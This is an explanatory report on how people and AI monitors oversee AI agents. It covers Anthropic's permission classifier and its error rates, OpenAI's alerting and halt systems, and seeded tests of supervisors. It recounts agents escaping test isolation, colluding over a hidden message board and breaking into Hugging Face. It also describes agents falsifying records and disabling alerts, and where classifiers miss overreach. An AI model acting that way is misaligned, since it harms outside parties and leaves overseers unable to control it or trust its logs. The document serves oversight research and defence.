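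People who review finished work also seem to become laxer with practice. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests (proposed sets of changes to a program) from AI agents. Over 11,429 reviews, the approval rate rose from 28% in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 42% in the last tenth, while comments fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of human-written changes to the same programs fell over the same months.

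The agents' code may have improved, which would justify approving more of it. Yu and colleagues did not measure its quality directly. They favor habituation as the explanation because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut their comments most, but good code needs fewer comments too. None of these studies planted the same fault in a plan, a prompt and a finished change, which would be the clearest way to test whether people review better at a higher level.

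### How the classifier decides

Anthropic's classifier is an AI monitor that can block an action as well as flag it. The company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the first version it released. Most actions never reach the classifier. Without its review, the agent may read and search files, and edit files inside the project folder, where a developer can review and undo the changes. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project go to the classifier unless the user has set a narrow rule that allows them.

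The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that a persuasive but wrong justification can't sway the decision. It also removes any text the agent has read in files and on web pages, which may contain planted instructions.

The decision then has up to two stages. A quick yes-or-no check leans toward blocking. If it flags the action, the model looks at the same information again and reasons through it before deciding. Anthropic measured the errors on 10,000 ordinary actions by its own staff, on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted, and on 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside:

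| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overreach missed | Artificial data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage reduces needless blocks from about 850 in 10,000 actions to about 40, but increases misses. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A request to tidy something up, for instance, isn't permission to overwrite its history.

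Even if the classifier rarely blocks harmless actions, most of its blocks may be wrong. If ten actions in 10,000 are dangerous, it blocks about eight of them along with 40 harmless ones. A person would find that ratio hard to live with, but the agent usually has to retry only once after a wrong block. It gets the reason for the block and looks for a safer way to do the job, or asks the user.

After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the person. If the agent is running unattended, the program ends instead. If 0.4% of actions are blocked needlessly, an agent would take about 5,000 actions to reach 20 needless blocks. Three in a row would almost never happen by chance, so a run of three suggests that the agent is stuck on something the classifier won't allow, rightly or wrongly. The person then has to judge a problem that two AI models couldn't resolve,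 and may not have watched the work that led to it.

Anthropic made this automatic mode the default for individual and team subscribers from August 14, 2026. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) records that a later release extended it to every plan.

### Objections to the comparison

Anthropic sells Claude Code, designed the test, and benefits if people stop interrupting the agent. It reports that business customers who use the automatic mode complete about 25% more pull requests. It also published unfavorable figures about the classifier, including the 17% miss rate, and warned that the classifier is no substitute for careful human review of critical systems.

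Anthropic also commissioned outside tests. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the classifier for two weeks. After Anthropic strengthened it, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across the attacks Apollo had shared and a set it had kept back. In a test by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts to hijack the agent with planted instructions succeeded. But even with the permission checks off, only 0.09% succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models, so that result is stronger evidence about the models than about the classifier.

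*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) put the automatic mode through a harder test, which Anthropic doesn't appear to have commissioned. Yan cites its finding that automated systems missed some actions beyond the user's authority when the requests were deliberately ambiguous. This matches Anthropic's own account of where the classifier goes wrong.

The testers also weren't putting anyone's database at risk, and being paid to finish a coding task gave them a reason to click "approve". Salerno and colleagues found that 31% of respondents were more careful at work than on personal projects, and some interviewees were less careful in isolated environments like the test's. Developers working on a live system would therefore probably do better than 13.6%.

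How much lower is unclear, because higher stakes don't reliably make people careful. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers of safety-critical systems reported approving actions without close review more often than other developers did, for six of seven types of action. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in automatic mode. This evidence is more realistic than the experiment, but users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. An AI model graded the harm, and the figures cover only flagged sessions.

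A supervisor's biggest concern should be that the classifier may make the same errors as the agent. Both are Anthropic models, and if both misjudge the same kind of action, the classifier will approve the agent's mistakes. Hiding the agent's explanations keeps them from affecting the classifier's decision, but it can't remove an error that both models learned in training. Tests that use dangerous commands written by people may not reveal these shared errors. The 52 real cases are better evidence because an agent attempted them, and the classifier missed more of those than of the artificial leaks.

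In Anthropic's test, people caught only six of the 116 commands the classifier let through, even though their different way of learning should help them notice its mistakes. A flaw in the classifier also affects everyone who uses it on the same day, whereas one inattentive developer endangers one project.

### Who still wants a person to approve

Amazon's security leadership has argued against routine approval on much the same grounds as Anthropic. Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, said in June 2026 that people asked to approve an agent's actions do a good job at first, then an acceptable one, and "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention* reports that he instead favors combining fixed bans on destructive actions, a maximum set of permissions for each agent, and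 narrower permissions for each task. Every agent has its own identity in the logs, and the person who deployed it is accountable for what it does.

Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon's cloud business, told Mint's *Amazon offers trustworthy AI agents with humans in charge* that people should be "on the loop", setting the limits. Clubic's *Pourquoi Amazon ne veut plus d’humains pour surveiller certaines IA* adds that he wants to end approval at a pace people can't sustain, but not human oversight itself. His approach depends on somebody being willing to write "never", and Yan's participants show that this is a weak point. Security engineers may be better at this than the public, but these studies didn't test them.

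Amazon has also increased human review after a failure. According to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, it added reviews by senior engineers for changes made with AI after an incident in which an AI agent drew bad advice from an outdated internal wiki and the company lost orders. The two positions are compatible because a senior engineer reading a whole change is a very different check from a developer clicking through 40 prompts.

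Defenders of human approval mostly want it for a short list of actions. IBM has joined with the security companies Yubico and Auth0 on a system in which agents handle routine work alone but need an identified person's approval for actions such as large payments. A Yubico product manager argues in TechRadar's *Why human-in-the-loop authorization is essential for securing AI agents* that a company must be able to prove who approved a damaging action. Yubico sells hardware keys that supply this proof, though they can't show whether the person read the request before approving it.

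Specialists at Amazon's cloud business and the SANS Institute, a security training organization, recommend that high-impact actions go to a person however confident the software is, according to Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (2026). They would let low-impact actions run unattended if the software's confidence is high. This makes sense because the classifier's confidence is least useful when it has mistaken a vague request for consent. Anthropic likewise recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

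A short list avoids most of the fatigue, but it doesn't guarantee attention. In Yan's second group, seven of the ten prompts concerned actions nobody had asked for, and people still approved 46% of those. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who reviewed line-by-line comparisons of changed code were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to sensitive files without checking. A prompt that shows what will change and whether anyone can undo it at least gives the reviewer something to check.

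## Responding to alerts about AI agents

Many AI agents work for hours with few or no approval prompts, so their supervisors need another way to find out when something has gone wrong. Companies increasingly use AI monitors, which are programs (often AI models themselves) that read an agent's actions or reasoning and raise alerts. The agent has usually already acted by the time an alert arrives. The supervisor has to decide whether the alert is right and whether to stop the work, which may involve thousands of agents.

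In March 2026, OpenAI published an account of how it monitored the coding agents its staff used. The monitor was then GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of the company's most powerful models. It read everything an agent had seen and done in a session, along with the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Over five months, tens of millions of sessions produced about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, roughly seven a day.

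That is far below the 150 alarms a day that Hollifield considers acceptable for a plant operator. But each alert about an agent probably takes much longer to check, because someone may have to read a long session and work out what the user wanted.

The number of alerts stays this low only if the monitor very rarely flags harmless work. Suppose there were 20 million sessions, which would mean that one in 20,000 led to a moderate alert. If the monitor had wrongly flagged 0.4% of sessions, the rate at which Anthropic's classifier needlessly blocked actions, staff would have received 80,000 false alerts, or more than 500 a day.

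A low number of alerts doesn't show how much the monitor missed. OpenAI said its monitor had flagged everything employees reported on their own, and more, but employees can report only what they notice.

### From a flag to a decision

OpenAI has since built a more elaborate system for the runs in which it trains and tests its models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how a flag reaches a person:

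1. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity each time it produces a token, which is a word or part of a word.
2. If a detector finds something suspicious, an automated investigator examines the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the events that led up to them. More powerful investigators take over if the concern remains.
3. The system aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of finding the activity.
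4. If the agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the alert gets the highest priority and pages the safety, security and research teams.
5. Those teams decide whether the alert is false and whether to pause the work.

A check that uses little computing power runs first, as in Anthropic's classifier. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the work it covers.

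Sometimes the alert goes to the person using the agent. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model built for long tasks took unwanted actions during internal use. OpenAI suspended access and added a monitor that pauses a session and alerts the user, who can let the agent continue if the monitor was wrong. Users know what they asked for, so they can often recognize a false alert quickly. But they also want the job finished, which gives them a reason to click "continue" even when the alert is correct.

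### The warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The test, called ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran it with some safeguards off to see what the models could do. It relied on an isolated environment to keep the agents away from the internet and from one another, but the isolation failed.

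METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, conducted the investigation with Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

The supervisors in this case were OpenAI's researchers and incident responders. In its technical report, OpenAI dates the warnings they received and what they did:

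- Late May. An internal team saw an agent using a message board that agents had improvised in an internal software service. The team also saw agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't have.
- June 27. A security tool raised an alert about network scanning inside the research environment. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the same internal service to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.
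- July 5. The service had gone down late the previous day under the load of the agents' activity. An alert led responders to discover that someone or something had taken over its administration. They took it offline, preserved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt version running within hours.
- July 7. The security tests resumed. Within about a day, agents had reached the internet again.
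- July 16. Hugging Face announced that an intruder had broken into its systems. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether its own data was affected.
- July 19. At 12:03 UTC, a security alert reported unusual activity by accounts linked to the internal service. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and began stopping the runs at 17:37.
- July 20. Responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them because of the break-in.

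### What each decision looked like at the time

A team noticed the internet access in May, but OpenAI has not said what the team did with the information. The access probably wasn't part of a hacking test, since the first known message came from a training run with an ordinary task, in which an agent was looking for a missing data file. But models often cheat during training, and OpenAI says most cases are simple, such as finding an answer on a public website. Staff who regularly see such cases could have assumed the new ones were also minor and needed a patch but not escalation.

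The on-call staff had a better excuse on June 27 because ExploitGym asks models to attack software, so responders should expect it to set off alerts about attack-like behavior. Suppose agents trigger a scanning alert in 50% of the runs in which they stay within the test and in 95% of the runs in which they go beyond it. The alert then multiplies the odds that they have gone beyond the test by only 1.9. If agents go beyond the test in 1% of runs, the alert raises the chance that they have done so from 1% to about 2%.

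The message board was much stronger evidence, because OpenAI had intended these agents to work alone. Suppose agents exchange messages in 1% of runs where they otherwise stay within the test and in 50% of runs where they don't. Finding messages then multiplies the odds that the agents went outside the test by another 50, raising the probability to about 49%. These figures are invented, but they show why the responders needed to explain the two findings separately. The hacking test explained the scanning but not the messages, just as the Lion Air crew's airspeed problem explained only some of what they saw.

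Whether to stop the run also depended on how much damage it could do if it continued. If the responders thought the worst outcome was a spoiled test inside OpenAI's own network, continuing would have seemed acceptable even at a 49% chance of trouble. The threshold for stopping is much lower if the run might be breaking into another company. If a needless pause costs $50,000 and letting a real break-in continue costs $5 million, a pause is justified once the chance of a break-in exceeds about 1%, so even the scanning alert would have been enough. The on-call staff may have estimated the likelihood of trouble quite well but badly underestimated the damage it could do.

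The fault was obvious, and on July 5 the responders quickly closed the route the agents had used and told the software's maker about the flaw. But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that rebuilding the service also cleared the message board. The repair therefore removed the most visible sign that agents were working together, although the preserved storage should have kept a copy of the board.

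According to OpenAI, the leaders handling the July 5 incident did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. One team had seen it in May, and responders had come across it again only eight days earlier. Information about Lion Air's faulty aircraft got lost between two crews in much the same way.

OpenAI restarted the tests on July 7 because it had fixed the faults it knew about. By its own account, it did not yet understand what the message board and the unintended internet access meant for containing the agents. The agents had spent days attacking a service that wasn't their assigned target, and the fixes did not change that behavior. It would have been better to find out why they did this before restarting, or to run a small trial first with someone watching the network.

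On July 17, OpenAI asked whether an intruder had reached its data on Hugging Face. Many companies keep data there, and checking is a normal precaution, so the inquiry seems strange only in hindsight. Still, OpenAI had learned less than two weeks earlier that agents in its own tests could take over a server. Someone who knew that, and also knew about the internet access in May, might have asked whether the intruder was one of OpenAI's own agents.

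The alert on July 19 finally led to the discovery, but more than five and a half hours passed before responders began stopping the runs. In that time, the agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. The alert may have contributed to the delay because it pointed to a group of accounts rather than a test. The responders had to work out what was causing the activity before they knew what to stop.

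### How much to allow for hindsight

Like most accident files, the list of warnings leaves out alerts that turned out to be harmless. OpenAI hasn't published how many alerts its hacking tests had set off before June 27, or how many of them were harmless. The on-call staff's advice on the next alert would look sound if they had correctly cleared 200 earlier ones, but careless if they had cleared only three.

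The scale of the attack also surprised people who had more time to think about it than an on-call engineer does. One of the outside investigators titled her essay *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. The responders couldn't fairly be expected to predict a coordinated break-in at another company, but agents were already communicating when they shouldn't have been, and that was enough reason to pause the run.

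OpenAI's own verdict differs slightly between two documents it published on August 26. The technical report says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while in the shorter summary OpenAI admits a mistake by saying they "should have".

Nobody independent has judged the responders' decisions. The three investigators from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, but the agreed scope left out the company's own investigation and its plans for fixing the problems. They studied what the agents did, using the messages and about 1,300 transcripts. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had AI agents do much of the analysis, and these were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the investigators' report, although METR says it removed nothing important beyond what the report notes.

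The public account of who knew what, and when, therefore comes from OpenAI. A reader commenting on the online version of the METR report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, criticized the company for these terms and called for the kind of access the NTSB has. The comparison is fair, because investigators of the Überlingen collision could reconstruct both crews' decisions second by second from the cockpit recordings, and nobody has published anything similar for OpenAI's on-call staff.

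### The 30-minute rule

Under rules OpenAI announced in August 2026, its monitoring system should notify staff within 30 minutes of finding concerning activity. The most severe alerts page people at any hour, and the people paged can end the experiment. If they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

Under the new rule, responders stop the run by a deadline unless they have a reason to let it continue. On June 27, the run continued because the responders saw no need to stop it.

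On July 19, the rule would have required a pause by about 12:33. That was about two hours before the agents stole the credentials for OpenAI's store of passwords and keys, and five hours before responders began stopping runs. To meet that deadline, the responders would also have needed to know which test the alert came from. OpenAI says it is building tools to find and halt all tests of a given type at once, which would let responders stop every hacking test while they looked for the one that raised the alert.

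The new rule might not have changed the decision on June 27, because the alert was accurate. Agents were scanning the network, but the responders considered this a nuisance alert, one that called for no action. If they had counted "the test explains it" as showing that the alert was false, the run would have continued under the new rule. To prevent this, OpenAI would have to require responders to show that the agents stayed within the limits of the test, not just that the test was supposed to produce this sort of behavior.

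A single cause could also produce more alerts than any team can judge in 30 minutes. If the monitor had flagged each of the roughly 700 agents that joined the attack, checking the alerts at half an hour each would have taken about 350 hours. Grouping the alerts by test, as control rooms group alarms by equipment, would help responders make one decision for all of them.

Half an hour to notify staff and half an hour to decide add up to an hour, on top of the time the monitor takes to detect a problem. In the July attack, the agents went from running code on one Hugging Face server to controlling parts of several clusters in under 13 hours. A response after an hour could have prevented most of that, but it may be too late with faster agents. OpenAI eventually wants to shut down severe cases automatically, and is working on a system that stops a test if the people it pages don't respond.

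OpenAI has also widened its rules to require monitoring for all tests and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) in which models use tools and are at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. In July, its monitors of agents' reasoning were not running on ExploitGym. To measure what a model can do, OpenAI had to turn off the safeguards that block dangerous actions, but a monitor that only reads and reports would not have blocked anything.

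OpenAI has also promised clearer rules about which teams must respond, who can stop a run, and who can approve restarting it. The rule about restarting addresses the July 7 decision, which the 30-minute rule doesn't cover.

### The rule's first public test

On September 20, 2026, a model in training got around its internet restrictions and exchanged messages with an outside chatbot. Infobae's *OpenAI creó un sistema para frenar a sus modelos de IA* (2026) gives the times from OpenAI's incident report. The table adds the time at which the 30-minute rule called for a pause:

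| Event | Time | Minutes since the first outside reply |
|---|---|---|
| The model receives its first reply from outside | 9:50 | 0 |
| The monitor raises an alert of the highest priority | 10:02 | 12 |
| A person acknowledges the alert | 10:05 | 15 |
| Deadline for a pause, unless staff can show that the alert is false | 10:32 | 42 |
| Someone stops the run by hand | 12:34 | 164 |

The monitor and the paging worked well, and a person was looking at the alert within 15 minutes. But the run continued for two hours past the deadline. OpenAI had expected it to stop automatically. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes the company as saying that the run's failure to stop led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped".

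The failed shutdown may have done more harm than having no automatic shutdown. If staff expect the system to stop any dangerous run, they may assume that a run that is still going isn't dangerous. The relief-valve light at Three Mile Island misled the operators in a similar way. A display that showed "stop ordered, run still active" would have removed at least that source of confusion.

Afterward, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models, and other work in which those models used tools, while it fixed and tested its safeguards. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), it also decided to start a new training run instead of resuming training of the model involved.

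### The halt system

In November, OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central system for stopping research work. Raj (2026) explains how it works in *Stopped in 35 secs*. Every research job gets an identification number when it starts. Each time the job needs output from a model, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. If a researcher or a monitor has ordered a stop, the job gets no more model output.

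The new system acts at the point where all of OpenAI's research programs have to request output from the model. A job's program may keep running after the stop, but it can't produce any further AI actions without the model. Because the programs vary a lot and change often, a stop that relied on each of them to shut itself down would probably fail somewhere.

A stop can take up to 35 seconds because the software stores each permission briefly instead of checking it for every request. OpenAI is trying to reduce this delay to zero. The 35 seconds start when Control Room receives the order, so they don't include the time a monitor takes to notice a problem or a person takes to decide. On September 20, the gap between the alert and the stop was 152 minutes. Control Room would have saved nearly all of that time if a monitor had sent the order automatically, but much less if staff had still been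 unsure whether to send it.

If Control Room breaks down, it blocks every request until it works again. This is reasonable for research, where an interruption wastes time and computing power but rarely endangers anyone. It could be a bad choice for a service that hospitals or emergency dispatchers depend on. OpenAI has installed the system only for its internal research and uses other methods to withdraw models from customers.

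OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on November 18, reports that the company now trains its most advanced models with no live internet access and monitors every internal use in which a model has tools. If a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet, the work stops automatically, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

Banning internet access altogether also makes the alerts easier to interpret. Before the July incident, some research jobs had limited access to outside websites, so a connection to one could be legitimate. If no training run may go online, every real connection is a violation, and an alert is false only if the detector is faulty. That makes it much safer to let software stop the run without asking anyone.

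### Evidence that the new measures work

OpenAI says that its current monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It based this claim on running its monitors on records of the incident afterward. For its reviews of those records, it also used findings from the investigation to improve the monitor's detection of the kinds of behavior involved. If the monitor behind the claim had the same improvements, a good result on this incident is weak evidence of how well it would do on a new one.

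OpenAI hasn't said how many false alerts the same monitor would have raised on other tests. A monitor that paged staff about every attack-like action in a hacking test would also have given more than a day's warning, but it would have sent so many useless pages that staff would soon have stopped believing it.

An earlier alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it. The June 27 alert came two weeks before the break-in, but the people who investigated it let the run continue. The monitor's advantage may be that it reads the agents' reasoning. A responder has much less to interpret in an agent's statement that it is breaking into another company's systems than in a report of network scanning.

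OpenAI has also tested its long-running model's monitor, which alerts users. It replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved and found that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. It judged all the misses to be low severity. In one of them, the model explored other machines without a good reason and tried, unsuccessfully, to get into some belonging to other employees. OpenAI's judgement may be right, but it was published on July 20, the same day the company discovered what another set of seemingly tolerable actions had led to.

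The September incident is better evidence, because nobody had prepared the monitor for that case and the alert still arrived in 12 minutes. But it is only one case, and it provides no evidence about incidents that no monitor detected. There is even less evidence for Control Room. OpenAI has released no independent test results and no figures on how often the system has stopped a job or how many of those stops were mistakes, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*.

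Agents can also interfere with alerts. METR found that in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, agents had made parts of the record of their own actions misleading, always on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors read, so the two organizations may be describing different records. *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* (Ghaffary, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed in October that agents working on two internal coding tasks had weakened or turned off alerts in a monitoring system. The company said it had no satisfying explanation yet.

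An AI agent might disable its own alarm, a risk that plant operators can usually ignore with a pump. People who supervise agents should therefore keep the monitor's settings out of the agents' reach and treat any change to those settings as an alert. They also need to check regularly that a monitor that has raised no alerts is still working.

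## Testing whether supervisors would catch a real failure

A supervisor who has never let a serious failure through may never have faced one. Suppose someone reviews 10,000 actions a year for an AI agent, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being dangerous. That person has a 37% chance of going a year without seeing a dangerous request. In such a year, a supervisor who approved everything unread would have the same safety record as one who checked every line.

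An organization can check whether supervisors would catch a real failure before one happens. It can run seeded tests, which place known problems among ordinary work, or drills in a simulator.

### Why people miss rare problems

People miss more targets when targets are rare, even if each one is just as easy to see. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that volunteers searching images in a 2005 study by Wolfe and colleagues missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. One explanation is that people who seldom find anything give up on each image sooner.

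Professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. Radiologists who screen for breast cancer in North America can expect three or four cancers per 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 cancer cases and 50 normal ones to a hospital's screening work over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half had cancer, they missed 12%. They knew they were in an experiment, which may have made them more careful and accounted for some of the difference.

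Most attempts to fix this have failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried in a later study, including having people search in pairs and making them answer more slowly. Only one remedy helped people find rare targets, but it also increased false alarms. It gave people bursts of trials in which targets were common and they learned immediately whether they had been right.

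*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviews other attempts to reduce the effect. Showing people which parts of an image they had not yet looked at didn't help. Filming them improved detection in general, but they still missed more targets when targets were rare. In one study, people picked out whatever most resembled the target, and rarity no longer affected their detection rate, but they had to flag something in every image. When another team asked people to say afterwards whether the item they had picked was really a target, people again missed more targets when targets were rare. A supervisor who judges an AI monitor's flags has much the same job as the people in that last experiment.

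*Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets faster and more accurately when the rewards for different targets were unequal, but that rarity still affected performance more than reward did.

*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) bases its conclusion on tests of 60 people. If it is right, shorter turns at the screen might help more than a better display. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018) cites airport data in which screeners' detection fell after ten minutes when the workload was high.

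### What seeding does to detection

Becker's team spread extra targets among the ordinary trials instead of presenting them in a burst. In their first experiment, 102 students searched 250 ordinary screens for a letter T among shapes resembling an L. A tenth of the screens contained a T. When the researchers mixed in 50 more screens that all contained a T, and pointed out the T after each answer, the students found more of the Ts on the ordinary screens. False alarms stayed below 2.2%. In a later experiment with two possible targets, adding such screens raised detection from 68.7% to 74.4%.

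The students improved only on targets like the seeded ones. When they had to look for both a T and an O but every seeded screen contained the same letter, they got no better at finding the other. Eye tracking in a further experiment showed that the students looked first at shapes that resembled the target they had seen most often, which may explain the result. In the same way, supervisors whose seeded tests all involve deleted databases might get better at noticing deletions but not leaked passwords.

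The seeding was also heavier than most workplaces could copy. The 50 extra screens raised the share of screens with a target from 10% to 25%.

### Seeded tests at airports

Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace the idea to a 1964 remark by the psychologist Donald Broadbent about radar monitors and industrial inspectors. Airports now use it on a large scale, under the name threat image projection.

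*Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) describes a way to test airport X-ray screeners while they work. Software inserts a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife at a random position in the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. In the study, it did this to about one cabin bag in 50. The screener has a limited time to report a threat. A message then shows whether the screener found a projected threat, missed one, or raised an alarm when there was no projection. After finding a projected threat, the screener examines the bag again without the projected image, because the bag may also contain a real threat.

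There is some evidence that this improves detection. Becker and colleagues cite research in which airports that adopted the system detected more threats than airports that had not, and screeners said it made the work more engaging. Those airports may have differed in other ways, and performance data from the US system are classified.

Scores on projected threats do seem to predict how well screeners detect real ones. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analyzed about 1.2 million projected threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which auditors tried to get real prohibited items past the same screeners. The screeners found 79% of the items. Those who scored one standard deviation above average had almost 50% higher odds of passing a covert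 test, equivalent to a detection rate of about 85% instead of 79%.

Screeners caught a larger share of projected threats than of real ones, so a screener who catches 90% of projected threats will probably catch less than 90% of real ones.

### How supervisors learn to spot the tests

Some projected threats look artificial, such as a bomb lying at an odd angle in a tray where the laptop, watch and belt are neatly lined up. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) had 83 professional screeners examine 600 threat projection images, with and without the threat. About one image in six had a flaw like this, which raised the detection rate by about 6.5 percentage points. Without such flaws, the airport's overall miss rate would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7%. That distortion is small, but planted problems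 in another field could be much easier to recognize.

Familiarity with the test images may matter more. Buser and colleagues found that airport screeners' average scores rose over four years, but could not tell whether the screeners had become more skilled or had learned to recognize the images. The airport replaced at least 10% of its images each year, so an image could stay in use for a decade.

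High scores also make it harder to tell people apart. Researchers recommend that at least 80% of the variation between people's scores should reflect real differences, not luck, before a score has consequences for an individual. Reaching that level took 159 tests per screener in the first six months and 324 in the last six, when most screeners were catching nearly everything. By then, 82% of screeners had seen fewer than 324 tests.

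Some airports attach rewards and penalties to test scores, which gives screeners a reason to look for tests instead of threats. A supervisor who has seen 50 planted problems and no real one may also mistake the first real one for a test. Airports reduce this risk by revealing a test only after the screener has responded. Planted alerts also take time to handle, so the software should stop adding them when a backlog of real alerts builds up.

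### How much a run of catches proves

Suppose a supervisor catches 20 seeded problems out of 20. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of catching n problems in a row is:

(1 − m)ⁿ

With 20 problems, this chance falls to 5% when m is about 14%. That value is the 95% upper bound, meaning that a supervisor with a higher miss rate would have had less than a 5% chance of such a good result. Longer runs bring the bound down slowly:

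| Problems caught in a row | Miss rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

Dividing three by the number of tests gives nearly the same bound for the longer runs. A single miss raises the bound from 14% to 22% for 20 tests and from 5% to 8% for 60.

These bounds hold only if the seeded problems are as hard to catch as real ones and one result doesn't affect the next. They also apply only to the person or group tested. If six supervisors each catch all ten of their seeded problems, the 60 catches help estimate the team's average, but any one supervisor could still be missing a quarter of all problems. Anthropic's comparison of people with its classifier gave each tester one dangerous command, so it was a good measure of the group's performance but a very poor one of any individual's.

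Running 60 tests at one per 50 items requires 3,000 items. A developer who gets 40 approval prompts per task would need 75 tasks to reach that number. A team that receives seven alerts a day, as OpenAI did for moderate alerts about its coding agents, would need more than a year. The team could finish in two months by adding one test alert a day, but then one alert in eight would be a test. Since people find common targets more easily than rare ones, the team would probably do better on the tests than on real failures.

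A supervisor who rejected everything would pass every test of this kind. Hofer and Schwaninger found that some cabin screeners almost never raised an alarm on a bag without a projected threat, while one raised alarms on 19% of such bags. Some of those alarms were correct because the bags contained real prohibited items. For checked baggage, the software can also show stored images of harmless bags and count the false alarms. An organization that tests people who approve AI agents' actions could likewise include unusual but harmless requests.

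### Drills for several failures at once

A seeded test usually presents one problem, but in a cascade the supervisor has to connect many signals. Instructors can reproduce this in a simulator drill by introducing a fault, letting its consequences spread, and adding the phone calls and unrelated problems that a real emergency brings. They also need to include the misleading signals, which Boeing left out when it tested pilots' responses to MCAS.

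Practice with predictable failures may not prepare people for unexpected ones. In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) gave 18 airline pilots three emergencies that they regularly practiced, including a stall and an engine failure on takeoff. The pilots responded correctly and similarly when the emergencies came in the familiar way, but their responses were less appropriate and varied widely when the emergencies came unexpectedly. They knew how to respond to a stall but had little practice recognizing an unannounced one.

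Varied drills seem to help. In *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events* (2018), Landman and colleagues had 20 pilots practice the same control failures in an unfamiliar aircraft, ten in a predictable way and ten in a varied, unpredictable way. The second group took longer to identify the failures during practice but did better in a surprise test afterwards, so an instructor who judged the methods by practice performance would have picked the wrong one. With only ten pilots per group and a test soon after training, the study can't show how large the benefit is or how long it lasts.

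In some drills, the right answer should also be to continue, as it was in the simulation where Koos surprised the Apollo 11 controllers with a computer alarm. If every drill ends in a shutdown, staff can pass by stopping at the first alert. Varied drills show how well a team diagnoses and decides, but people in a simulator still know that something will go wrong. Unannounced seeded tests show whether they notice a problem on an ordinary day.

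### What to record

Five measures cover most of what an organization needs from tests and daily work:

- **Detection rate.** Record the share of seeded problems that supervisors catch, separately for each type of problem and with the number of tests. A good average can include a type that nobody catches.
- **Time to decision.** Measure from the alert to the decision to stop or continue, not just to the moment someone acknowledges it. At OpenAI on September 20, the acknowledgment came quickly but the stop did not.
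- **False stops.** Count how often supervisors stop harmless work, and how long it takes to restart.
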